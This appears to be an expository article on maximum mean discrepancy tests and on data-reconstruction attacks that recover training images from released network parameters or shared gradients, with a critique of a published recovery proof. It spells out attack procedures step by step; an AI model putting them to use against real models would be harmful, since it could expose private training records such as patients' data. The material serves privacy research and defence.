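*Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet, 2010) proves that a continuous kernel on a compact set is universal exactly when its embedding separates all finite signed measures on that set, not only those concentrated at finitely many points. The Gaussian kernel does this on every compact set and on the whole space. The sinc kernel is not characteristic on the whole line, but it is universal on every compact set, so it separates any two finite datasets. It can do so because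 a finite sum of waves that is zero over an interval of frequencies is zero at every frequency.

### How the inner product scales a difference

The features determine which pairs of datasets have an MMD of zero. The size of a nonzero MMD also depends on how the inner product weights those features. With φ(x) = (x, cx²) and c > 0, the datasets {0, 2} and {1, 1} have an MMD of c. Every positive c separates the same pairs of datasets, but a small c makes a difference in the mean of the squares hard to detect from samples.

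Suppose P produces 0 or 2 with equal probability and Q always produces 1. Their squared MMD is c². In a sample of n records from P, the average of x has variance 1/n around 1, and the average of cx² has variance 4c²/n around 2c. Sampling noise therefore adds (1 + 4c²)/n to the squared MMD on average. With 100 records and c = 1, the true value is 1 and the noise adds 0.05. With c = 0.01, the true value is 0.0001 and the noise adds about 0.01, a hundred times as much. At that c, it takes about 10,000 records for the noise to fall to the size of the true value.

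In a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth has this role. The entries of its feature vector include x/σ, x²/σ² and so on, so a large σ shrinks the higher powers most. For the same P and Q,

MMD² = 1.5 + 0.5·exp(−2/σ²) − 2·exp(−1/2σ²),

which takes these values:

| Bandwidth σ | Squared MMD | Average added by chance with 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |

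At σ = 10 the frequencies ω are mostly around 0.1, where D(ω) = (1 − cos ω)² is about ω⁴/4, which is tiny. At σ = 0.1 they are around 10 and spread over many cycles of the cosine, so D(ω) averages 1.5.

The bandwidth can also be pictured as setting the amount of random noise added to the records. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues show that, for kernels such as the Gaussian, the MMD is proportional to the ordinary (root of summed squares) distance between two densities after adding this noise. For the Gaussian kernel, the noise has standard deviation σ/√2 and mostly hides differences on a much finer scale.

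A narrow bandwidth did best in the table because P and Q consist of repeated values. With continuous measurements, two records are almost never identical. If σ is far smaller than the gaps between records, each record is similar only to itself, and the biased estimate is 1/n + 1/m however the records are split between the two samples. Every shuffle in a permutation test then gives the same value, so the p-value is 1 no matter how different the distributions are.

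Even with a sensible bandwidth, some differences between distributions are hard to detect with the MMD. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues multiplied a density by a ripple, 1 + α·sin(νπx), and estimated the squared MMD between the result and the original from 1,000 samples of each. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate fell towards zero as the ripple's frequency ν increased, although its amplitude α did not shrink. They also prove, under mild conditions on the kernel, that two different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD, even though a characteristic kernel guarantees that it is above zero.

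### Choosing a kernel

The values in the table are on different scales, so they do not show which bandwidth is best. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) therefore compares kernels by the power of a permutation test, the probability that the test detects a real difference. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* notes that this power is highly sensitive to the kernel and its bandwidth.

The oldest rule of thumb is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of records in the pooled sample. The pooled records 0, 2, 1 and 1 have six pairwise distances (2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0), so σ = 1. The rule takes very little compute, and it leaves the permutation test valid because shuffling the labels does not change the pooled sample. It works poorly when the distributions differ on a finer scale than the overall spread of the data. If both distributions consist of several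 distant clusters and differ only in the shape of each cluster, the median distance is roughly the distance between clusters, and a kernel that wide smooths out the differences in shape.

A more careful method is to look for the kernel with the highest power. For large samples, the power depends mainly on

√n × MMD²/s,

where s measures how much the estimate of the squared MMD varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends this result to samples of different sizes, with n as the size of the smaller one. One can estimate the ratio MMD²/s from data and adjust the kernel to increase it. The ratio has the advantage that multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change it, whereas the MMD itself can be made as large as one likes in that way.

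The adjustable kernel may be a Gaussian with one free bandwidth or something much more flexible. In 2020, Feng Liu and colleagues introduced deep kernels for this purpose. A neural network turns each record into a short vector, a Gaussian kernel compares the vectors, and training adjusts the network to increase the estimated ratio. Training has to use different records from the test, because a flexible kernel can always be fitted to some chance difference between two samples, and a test on the same records would count that difference as real. This split leaves fewer records for the test.

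Aggregated tests avoid the split by running the MMD test on all the data with a range of bandwidths. An aggregated test detects a difference between the distributions if any individual test does. Each individual test has to be stricter than usual to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, and Antonin Schrab and colleagues use the shuffles to work out how strict. Tests with different bandwidths tend to raise false alarms on the same shuffles, so the correction is milder than it would be for unrelated tests.

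*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) found that combining kernels could improve power significantly, though one of its mixtures brought no such gain. Adjusting the MMD for the lengths of the two mean embeddings can also improve power. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025), the adjusted test had higher average power than the ordinary test with the same kernel, for each of the four kinds of kernel tried, including deep kernels. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* compared MMD with tests based on other measures of difference and found that no test was best throughout. It describes MMD as suitable for smooth differences, but warns that the test might miss differences that are subtle or confined to a small region.

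### Records with many entries

Power also tends to fall as records get longer, and a simple calculation shows one reason. Suppose each record has d independent measurements, all normal with variance 1, and P and Q differ only in the mean of one measurement, by half a standard deviation. With φ(x) = x the squared MMD is 0.25 whatever the value of d. But the estimate is a sum of d squared differences, and all but one of them are pure chance. With 100 records from each distribution and a false alarm rate of 5%, the power is:

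| Measurements per record | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

At 1,000 measurements, the test is barely better than one that ignores the data and raises an alarm 5% of the time. It loses power because the measurements that don't shift dilute the signal from those that do. If all the measurements shifted by half a standard deviation, the power would rise with the number of measurements, d.

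A Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic has much the same problem. For normal data with 1,000 measurements per record, the distances between records are all about 45, give or take 1. With σ = 45, nearly every kernel value is about exp(−1/2), or 0.61, and over that small range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) makes the same point about wide bandwidths in general, where the test reduces to one on squared Euclidean distances. Such a test compares only the means, so a kernel that is characteristic in theory behaves in practice almost like φ(x) = x.

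That work proposes a test that concentrates on a few directions in the Hilbert space, selected from the data. In a simulated comparison, the test's power stayed close to 100% at every bandwidth, including ones wide enough to flatten the kernel in this way. The gain depends on the difference between the distributions lying mostly in a few directions.

Deep kernels reduce the dilution by using a network to map records to short vectors before comparing them, which brings back the limits of the feature map. If the network gives two different records the same vector, no kernel on those vectors can tell the records apart. Adding a small multiple of a Gaussian kernel on the original records restores the guarantee, because the squared MMD of a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs. In samples of ordinary size, the added term may still be too small to distinguish from noise.

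## Reconstruction attacks that match sums of gradients

Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training records' gradients to a model's parameters, so the total change over training is also a weighted sum of gradients from every record. The attacks in this section recover that sum from a released model and search for records that would produce it. Researchers later used MMD to analyse these attacks.

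### Classifiers trained long past zero errors

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, attacked neural networks that sort records into two classes. Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a table of adjustable weights, and every layer but the last then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The width of a layer is the number of values it computes. The last layer outputs one number, f(θ; x), whose sign gives the predicted class. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the product q = y·f(θ; x) is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)).

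The networks are also homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Once such a network classifies every training record correctly, larger parameters make every q larger and the loss smaller. The parameters therefore grow as long as training continues and never reach a stationary point. Their direction converges, however, as Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, had proved.

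The reason this helps an attacker is roughly as follows. A step of gradient descent adds to θ a small multiple of

Σ yᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ) / (1 + e^(qᵢ)),

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output, not of its loss. If θ grows in a fixed direction, these sums must point in that direction too, so θ is itself proportional to a weighted sum of the records' gradients. The factor 1/(1 + e^q) is close to e^(−q) when q is large, so a record with q = 20 counts about 22,000 times less than one with q = 10. In the limit, only the records with the smallest q keep any weight. These are the records on the margin, the ones nearest to being misclassified. The result is

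θ = Σ λᵢyᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ),

where λᵢ is never negative and is zero for every record off the margin.

The gradient of the linear classifier f(θ; x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with respect to θ is the record x itself. If the training records are (1, 1) with label +1, (−1, 1) with label −1 and (5, 2) with label +1, training settles on the direction θ = (1, 0), which is ½·(1, 1) − ½·(−1, 1). The record (5, 2) has weight zero in this sum, and replacing it by (9, −4) would give the same direction, so no attack on the fully trained classifier can recover it.

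To run the attack, Haim and colleagues choose M candidate records zⱼ at random, label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a weight wⱼ. They then adjust the candidates and the weights to reduce

‖θ − Σ wⱼyⱼ∇f(θ; zⱼ)‖²,

with penalties for negative weights and for pixel values outside the allowed range. M can be anything from 2N upwards, so an upper bound on N is enough. Surplus candidates can take weight zero or share a training record between them.

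The first test used 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random candidates, the attack recovered all 20 points with a little noise. The main tests each used 500 images, either MNIST digits classified as odd or even, or small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 classified as animals or vehicles. After a million passes over the data, the networks had no training errors and correctly classified 88.0% of new digits and 77.6% of new photographs. The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the equation predicts.

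These conditions favoured the attack. It worked much better when the first layer's weights started out extremely small, and it failed on convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time. Haim and colleagues also ran it 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates, and found the best ones by comparing them with the training images, which a real attacker could not do.

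### Matching the change in the parameters

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, could not reliably reproduce these results without careful tuning, and found a likely cause. When they ran the 2022 attack, the squared length of the parameter vector θ was about 333 before training and 377 after. The random starting values still made up much of θ, so θ could not be close to a sum of gradients at the training records.

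To remedy this, they subtracted the starting values and matched the change Δθ = θ_final − θ₀. The attacker must therefore know θ₀. Developers who train from scratch rarely publish it, but many others fine-tune a public model on their own data, and then the public model is θ₀. In federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data, the participants see the parameters at regular intervals.

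The equation for Δθ is easiest to derive for the squared loss ½(y − f(θ; x))². In each short interval of training, record i adds to θ a small multiple of

(yᵢ − f(θ; xᵢ)) ∇f(θ; xᵢ).

The error in brackets shrinks as training goes on. In a very wide network the gradient ∇f(θ; xᵢ) hardly changes, because there are so many parameters that each needs to move only slightly. Treating the gradient as constant and adding up the errors gives

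Δθ = Σ αᵢ∇f(θ₀; xᵢ),

where αᵢ is the total error on record i over the whole of training, times the step size. The sum has this form whenever training stops, so the attack does not need a network that has converged.

Treating ∇f(θ; x) as a feature vector φ(x) gives a kernel, k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(θ; x), ∇f(θ; x′)⟩, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Assuming that the gradients stay constant during training therefore means assuming that this kernel stays constant too.

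The attacker needs θ₀, θ_final and the network's architecture, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute Δθ.
2. Create M candidates zⱼ made of random noise, each with a random weight wⱼ between −0.5 and 0.5. Loo and colleagues used M = 2N.
3. Compute the gradient of the trained network's output at each candidate, multiply it by the candidate's weight, and add the results.
4. Compute the reconstruction loss ‖Δθ − Σ wⱼ∇f(zⱼ)‖².
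5. Work out how the loss changes with every pixel and every weight, and move them all a little in the direction that reduces it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, in these experiments 80,000 times, and return the candidates.

Step 5 needs a small adjustment because the derivative of ReLU is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Loo and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve during the attack and gradually sharpen it. The attack does not have to guess the labels, because the weights can take either sign and absorb them.

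### Which networks are easy to attack

Loo and colleagues used the same two image tasks, with training sets of 20 to 500 images and fully connected networks with two hidden layers, 256 to 4,096 units wide. To score an attack, they computed the squared pixel distance from every training image to every candidate, then repeatedly paired the closest training image and candidate and removed both, until each training image had a partner.

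Small training sets were the easiest to reconstruct, and more images could be reconstructed from wider networks. For a given width, reconstruction quality was good up to a certain number of images and then dropped sharply. With 200 digits and a width of 1,024, it dropped at about the 80th image. At a width of 4,096, the best reconstructions differed from the originals only by a little noise.

The average reconstruction error closely tracked how much the kernel changed during training, and was lower when the kernel changed less. Loo and colleagues measured this change by computing the table of kernel values between all the training images before and after training, treating each table as one long vector, and taking one minus the cosine of the angle between the two. This correlation alone is weak evidence for a cause, since small training sets and wide networks could also help the attacker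 for other reasons. Loo and colleagues found stronger evidence by training linearised versions of the networks, whose gradients are constant by construction. At the same width, the attack recovered more images from these networks, and with better quality.

Two further results fit this explanation. Networks that sorted images into ten classes instead of two had kernels that moved less (by at most about 0.02 on CIFAR-10, against 0.09 with two classes) and were easier to attack. Stopping training early also generally made the attack more accurate, even though developers do it to avoid fitting the training data too closely, which might be expected to protect the data. Loo and colleagues suggest that this is because the kernel has less time to move and the records' weights are more equal early in training.

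The attack was weaker in conditions closer to practice, such as with deeper convolutional networks and images of 64 × 64 pixels. When Loo and colleagues fine-tuned a public image classifier, ResNet-18, on one to five pictures per class, the attack recovered some of the pictures, at limited quality. At a similar network width, it was clearly better than the 2022 attack for the first 50 or so digits, after which both did poorly, but it was worse on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The comparison was biased towards the 2022 attack, because that attack's settings had been chosen using the training images.

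When the attack uses fewer candidates than there are training records, it mostly returns blends of records. Loo and colleagues reconstructed 20 images from a network trained on 500 photographs, and most resembled class averages. For digits, the blends still captured much of what the network had learned. New networks trained only on 20 blends classified 88% of digits correctly, compared with 93% for networks trained on all 500 images and 74% for networks trained on 20 random ones. For photographs, training on the blends improved accuracy over random images by less than two percentage points.

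### Why unusual records are the most exposed

Attacks of this kind recover some records better than others. Loo and colleagues found that images with larger weights |α| tended to have lower reconstruction error, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.75 across eight combinations of task, width and training-set size.

If the attacker has matched every record except one, the missing record x adds α²k(x, x) to the loss, where α is its weight. Leaving out a record with a tiny weight therefore barely raises the loss, so minimising the loss does little to recover it.

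A record has a large weight if the network was slow to fit it, since α is the accumulated error. Take a very wide network whose output is zero before training, and two records with k(x, x) = 1 for each and k(x₁, x₂) = 0.9, so that the network treats them as very similar. Fitting both labels requires

α₁ + 0.9α₂ = y₁ and 0.9α₁ + α₂ = y₂.

If both labels are 1, both weights are 0.53. If the labels are 1 and −1, the weights are 10 and −10, because the network has to separate two records that it represents almost identically. Loo and colleagues show that a record's weight is zero exactly when the other records already predict its label perfectly. Typical members of a class are therefore fairly safe, but unusual ones are exposed. In medical data, the unusual records may well belong to the patients whom exposure would harm most.

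Removing the exposed records does not protect the rest. Loo and colleagues trained a network on 900 photographs, deleted the 20 that the attack recovered best, trained again on the remainder, and repeated this many times. Each round exposed other images that had been hard to recover before, even though the researchers made the network narrower as the training set shrank.

### Gradient inversion, the one-step case

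If training consists of a single step, Δθ is the gradient of the loss on one batch of records, times the step size. Zhu, Liu and Han had already attacked this case in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They considered groups, such as several hospitals, that train a model together by sharing gradients instead of patient records. Many people thought gradients were safe to share.

The attacker starts with a random input and a random label, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both until it matches the gradient that another participant sent. In tests on four image datasets, the mean squared error per pixel was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, against more than 0.2 for an earlier method. On a language model, the attack recovered three sentences almost word for word. All these experiments used networks with random, untrained parameters. Adding random noise with a variance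 of 0.001 to the gradients lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.3% and did not stop the attack. A variance of 0.01 stopped it but lowered accuracy to 45.3%. Setting more than about 20% of the gradient's entries to zero worked better than adding noise.

Gradient inversion has since become a research field. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks now target large batches and language models, and use information that accumulates over several rounds of training. These attackers see much more than someone who has only the finished model, because they receive updates that are each computed from a few records.

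### Attacks on finished models since 2022

Work on trained models has extended the equation to more kinds of training. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, adapted the 2022 attack to several classes. When each network was trained on 500 photographs, the attack recovered 101 of them well from a network with ten classes and 40 from one with two. They attribute the difference to more records lying on a margin when there are more classes.

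They also found a way around the long training and the tiny starting weights. Many developers add a penalty (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, called weight decay, to keep the parameters small. At a stationary point of the penalised loss,

cθ = −Σ ℓ′ᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of record i's loss with respect to the network's output. The parameters are again a weighted sum of gradients, this time for any smooth loss and without the theory of margins. A record's weight depends on the error that remains on it, and the records with the highest loss were again the easiest to recover. For some strengths of the penalty, networks leaked more images than the networks of 2022 had, and the attack worked on a small convolutional network for the first time. So a common precaution against overfitting can make reconstruction easier. Size still mattered a great deal. From networks trained on 10 images,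 the attack could recover all of them, but with 500 images it recovered at most 8% in the same experiment. With 5,000 images and a width of 10,000, it still recovered some.

Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) applied the gradient-matching attack to larger images in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. In transfer learning, a developer passes images through a large public model, which turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. In the paper's experiments, each embedding had 768 numbers, and each classifier learned from 100 pictures of food or wildlife. Oz and colleagues ran the attack on the classifier to recover embeddings, then searched for images that the public model would turn into those embeddings. Many of the resulting images clearly resembled particular training pictures.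 The attack produced 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings, and converting one into an image took about 30 minutes, so they grouped the candidates into clusters and converted one representative of each. This way of choosing candidates does not require the training data.

Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, argue that gradient matching is too fragile for practical use because it requires long training at very low learning rates and is disrupted by even the small amounts of noise used in differentially private training. The objection about long training applies mainly to the margin-based attacks, since Loo and colleagues succeeded against networks whose training had stopped early, though they too used low learning rates. Maciazek and Allison instead trained a second network to turn a classifier's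 weights into an image, using many classifiers whose training data they knew. For classifiers trained on 10 images, it produced a close match to a training image in 22% to 43% of cases, depending on the dataset, at a threshold where only 1% of its outputs matched an unrelated set of 10 images by chance. With 40 training images, the rate was about 5%.

The latest gradient-matching attacks use only part of the parameters. A network's output is its last layer's weights multiplied by the values that the layer before it computes, so the gradient with respect to those weights is just these values, which are quick to compute. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) matches the change in the last layer's weights. At each step it also computes the best weights for the current candidates in the sum exactly, instead of searching for them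 as earlier attacks did. The loss is the squared length of the part of the change that the weighted sum of the candidates' gradients doesn't account for.

When the model's first layer was random and never trained, the attack recovered all 100 photographs of frogs and trucks, and they looked the same as the originals, although some runs returned photographic negatives. It also worked on a two-layer network with ten classes and 100 images, and on deep residual networks with 10 images. The networks were very large for such tasks. Four last-layer weights for every pixel value in 100 images comes to about 1.2 million weights, which in a ten-class network requires a hidden layer roughly 123,000 units wide. The attack began to succeed only when the last layer had about as many weights as the training set had pixel values.

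Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, reduced the width needed by using the first layer as well. Every update to the first layer's weights is a combination of the training inputs, so the attacker can use the change in these weights to limit the search to such combinations. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, this means searching for 100 numbers per image instead of 3,072. On artificial data with 60 numbers per record that varied in only 30 directions, the method roughly halved the width at which reconstruction worked. On CIFAR-10, with networks of two to five layers, matching all the parameters worked better at moderate widths, while matching only the last layer worked better, and was much faster, for wide networks.

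Training sets in this work are still tiny by commercial standards. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the margin equation to test whether given records were in the training set, notes that reconstruction attacks based on the same equation are limited to a few thousand examples and mostly target simple fully connected networks. The closest match to current practice is a small classifier trained on a few dozen private records on top of a public model.

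### The common form

All the gradient-matching attacks have a target vector t, which the attacker computes from the released parameters or receives directly, and look for candidates and weights such that

t ≈ w₁φ(z₁) + … + w_Mφ(z_M),

where φ(z) is the gradient of the network's output at z with respect to some or all of the parameters. They differ in the target and in what determines the training records' true weights:

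| Attack | Target t | A training record's weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Margin equation (2022) | final parameters | whether it lies on the margin |
| Weight decay (2023) | final parameters | its remaining error |
| Change in parameters (2024) | final minus initial parameters | its total error over training |
| Last layer only (2026) | change in the last layer's weights | its total error over training |
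| Gradient inversion (2019) | gradient of one batch | its error at that step |

If the target is exactly the training records' weighted sum, Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), the reconstruction loss is

‖Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ) − Σ wⱼφ(zⱼ)‖².

This is the squared MMD between two weighted collections of records, the training data and the attacker's candidates, with the neural tangent kernel as k. Computing an MMD ordinarily requires both collections, but the attacker has only the candidates and gets the mean embedding of the training data from the released parameters. Loo and colleagues used this fact to prove that a loss of zero means full recovery for infinitely wide networks. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studies the other sets of points that can satisfy the margin equation in networks of ordinary size.

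## Proofs that a zero reconstruction loss recovers the training set

When the reconstruction loss is zero, the weighted gradients of the attacker's candidates add up to the same total as those of the training records. Different datasets can have the same total, so a zero loss does not by itself show that the candidates are the training records. Loo and colleagues gave the first proof that the candidates must match the training records, which covers infinitely wide networks. Tansley and colleagues have since adapted it to a simpler kind of network with finite width.

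### The neural tangent kernel of a very wide network

Take a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input):

f(θ; x) = √(2/m) · Σ vᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x).

Unit r has a weight vector wᵣ and an output weight vᵣ, and the developer draws all of them from a standard normal distribution before training. The inner product of the network's gradients at two records x and x′ is

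(2/m) Σ [ max(0, wᵣ·x) · max(0, wᵣ·x′) + vᵣ² (x·x′) Iᵣ ],

where Iᵣ is 1 if unit r has a positive input on both records and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the weight vectors.

This is an average over m random units, so two networks with different starting weights have different kernels. As m grows, the average approaches its expected value. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for networks of any depth. They also proved that the kernel stays at its limit over any fixed length of training if the total error over that time stays bounded. In their proof, the change in the kernel shrinks like one over the square root of the width. They assumed a smooth activation function (the function each unit applies to its input), which excludes ReLU, but thought the assumption unnecessary.

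The squared loss suits this theory because the errors shrink towards zero as the network fits its data. When a classifier is trained on the logistic loss, its parameters keep growing, and *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports that the classifier's kernel moves away from the limit.

For records of length 1, the limiting kernel of the network above has a short formula. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give one that simplifies to

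k(x, x′) = u + (2u·arcsin u + √(1 − u²))/π, with u = x·x′.

It equals 2 for identical records, 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for exact opposites.

### Loo and colleagues' theorem

The theorem assumes that all training records and candidates lie on the unit sphere. If the reconstruction loss tends to zero as the network's width grows, the candidates converge to the training records with probability approaching one.

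The proof starts from the change in the parameters, Δθ = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), where φ(x) is the gradient of the output at x. An infinitely wide network behaves like a linear function of its parameters, so its output after training is f(θ₀; x) + ⟨Δθ, φ(x)⟩. If training continues until the network fits every label, substituting the formula for Δθ gives one equation for each record:

Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)αⱼ = yᵢ − f(θ₀; xᵢ).

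These N equations determine the N weights. The rest of the proof does not use these equations, so it also applies to networks whose training stopped early.

Loo and colleagues replace the network's kernel with its infinite-width limit, which makes the reconstruction loss the squared MMD between P = Σ αᵢδ(xᵢ) for the training records and Q = Σ wⱼδ(zⱼ) for the candidates. Both are signed measures, because a record that pulls the output down has a negative weight. A characteristic kernel would therefore not be enough, but a universal one separates all signed measures on the sphere. A loss of zero then implies P = Q, so every training record with a nonzero weight must be among the candidates.

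The published proof does not fully justify replacing the kernel. The training records' gradients come from the untrained network, while the attacker computes gradients from the trained one. Loo and colleagues rely on the kernel having the same limit before and after training, but the loss also contains inner products between gradients from the two networks. If training rotated every gradient in the same way, these inner products would change even though the kernel would not. The gradients themselves must therefore barely change during training.

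In the one-hidden-layer network, the gradients before and after training match in the limit of infinite width m. Training moves each network weight by about 1/√m, so only a fraction of about 1/√m of the hidden units switch on or off for a given record, and the squared change in the gradient is also about 1/√m. At any finite width the gradients still differ, so even the true records with their true weights give a reconstruction loss above zero.

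A second gap is that Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers a pair of records fixed in advance, but an attacker chooses candidates after seeing the network and might choose ones where this network's kernel is far from its limit. The proof therefore needs the kernel to be close to its limit at all pairs of points on the sphere at once. It also needs the attacker's weights to grow slowly enough not to magnify the remaining error.

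### Zero weights, duplicates and spurious candidates

A record with weight zero does not appear in P, so the attack cannot recover it. For example, suppose three records have labels 1, −1 and 0, the third is equally similar to the other two, and the network's output is zero before training. The equations above then give the third record a weight of zero, and a network trained without it would have the same parameters.

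Loo and colleagues say that such an exact coincidence has probability zero. This is true if the starting output is random, as in a standard wide network, where Jacot and colleagues show that it follows a normal distribution. It is not true if developers set the starting output to zero and use round-number labels, as the example shows.

If a record occurs several times in the training set, the attacker cannot learn the number of copies once the network has fitted the label. The copies have the same gradient, so only the sum of their weights enters Δθ, which is the same as if the record had occurred once. If a picture occurs twice with the labels 1 and −1, the network's output for it converges to 0, and the result is the same as for one copy with the label 0.

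The attacker's list may also contain points unrelated to the training data. A candidate with weight zero can be anywhere, and so can two identical candidates whose weights cancel, such as 5 and −5. The attacker has to merge identical candidates, add their weights and discard those with a total of zero. The remaining candidates are the distinct training records with nonzero weights. If training reached zero error, running the trained model on these records gives their labels.

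### From a small loss to nearby points

No real attack reaches a loss of exactly zero, and the theorem is about a loss that tends to zero. Loo and colleagues finish the proof by observing that the MMD and the kernel are continuous. But continuity implies only that candidates close to the training records have a small loss, and the theorem needs the converse, that candidates with a small loss are close to the training records.

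Part of the converse is false, because a small loss does not imply that every candidate is near a training record. For example, suppose a perfect reconstruction is given two extra candidates, with weights 10 and −10, at points a millionth of a radian apart. With the kernel above, they add only about 0.00006 to the loss, whereas leaving out a record with weight 1 can add as much as 2. The loss tends to zero as the two points approach each other, wherever on the sphere they are.

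The other half, that every training record has a candidate near it, does hold for ReLU networks with bias terms. The argument uses MMD as the largest difference in means. Let b be a function that equals 1 at the training record xⱼ and falls smoothly to 0 at distance Δ, where Δ is smaller than the distance to any other training record. Under P the weighted sum of b is αⱼ. If no candidate lies within Δ of xⱼ, the sum under Q is 0, and therefore

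MMD(P, Q) ≥ |αⱼ| / ‖b‖,

however large the attacker's weights are. This requires b to belong to the kernel's Hilbert space, and some kernels, such as the Gaussian, have no functions that vanish over a whole region. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that the space of the ReLU kernel with biases contains every function on the sphere of the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖). These include all sufficiently smooth functions, b among them.

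For a narrow bump, ‖b‖ grows like 1/√Δ, so the distance from a training record to the nearest candidate is at most proportional to the loss divided by αⱼ². The constant of proportionality depends on the number of entries in a record and may be very large for images. The theorem assumes that the loss tends to zero, so it doesn't help an attacker whose search gets stuck, and nobody has shown that gradient descent on the candidates makes the loss tend to zero.

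### Which networks have a universal kernel

Loo and colleagues cite Jacot and colleagues for the universality of the kernel on the sphere, but Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is strictly positive definite there, for networks with at least two layers of weights, bias terms and a non-polynomial activation function. This is enough for a loss of zero to imply P = Q, because an attack only compares finite sets of points.

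Universality also follows. Functions on a sphere split into frequencies 0, 1, 2 and so on, much as functions on a circle split into sines and cosines. A kernel that depends only on u = x·x′ is universal if it puts positive weight on every frequency. Jacot and colleagues' proof shows that the kernel's power series has positive coefficients on infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers of u. The power uⁿ contains the frequencies n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, all with positive weight, so these powers cover every frequency. Geifman and colleagues proved the same result directly for ReLU networks with biases at any depth.

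The bias terms are essential when there is only one hidden layer. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues proved in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) that a ReLU network of this kind without biases cannot represent the frequencies 3, 5, 7 and so on. Bietti and Mairal proved that its neural tangent kernel gives these frequencies zero weight. This can be seen in the kernel's formula, where every term except the first, u, is unchanged when u changes sign. This happens because max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so each unit computes a linear function plus an even one.

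The gradients inherit this property. For an output weight, the gradient at x minus the gradient at −x is a multiple of wᵣ·x, and for a weight vector it is a multiple of x. The difference φ(x) − φ(−x) is therefore linear in x. So if some records and weights satisfy c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, then

c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ) = c₁φ(−x₁) + … + cₙφ(−xₙ).

Suppose the training set is three points on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°, which add up to zero. All three have label 1, and the network's output starts at zero. Each point has weight 0.53, and the trained network outputs 1 at all three. It also outputs 1 at the opposite points, 60°, 180° and 300°. Training on those points would produce the same parameters, so no attack can determine which set the developer used.

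Real records rarely balance in this way, but an attacker with spare candidates can go wrong without it. Rearranging the identity for the three points gives

φ(0°) = φ(60°) + φ(180°) + φ(300°) − φ(120°) − φ(240°).

The same holds for any record in any number of dimensions, on any circle through it centred at the origin. Five wrong candidates can therefore replace one training record without increasing the reconstruction loss. With M = 2N candidates, as in Loo and colleagues' attack, this is possible whenever there are at least four training records, so the theorem is false for these networks.

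An attacker who knew N and used exactly N candidates would face fewer wrong solutions. The only ones left would replace some of the records with their negatives, which requires the weighted sum of the replaced records to be zero. This is impossible if the records are linearly independent, as photographs usually are when there are fewer of them than pixels in each one.

Loo and colleagues state the theorem without naming an architecture, so it needs an exception for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks without biases. Their experiments are unaffected because their networks had biases and two hidden layers, and either feature alone avoids the exception. Biases add 1/2 + arcsin(u)/π to the kernel, and this term contains every odd power of u. A second hidden layer applies a function with a quadratic term to a sum containing u and all the even powers of u, and expanding the square produces the odd powers.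 Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, analyse the deeper kernels. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) reports experiments in which deeper networks without biases appeared universal.

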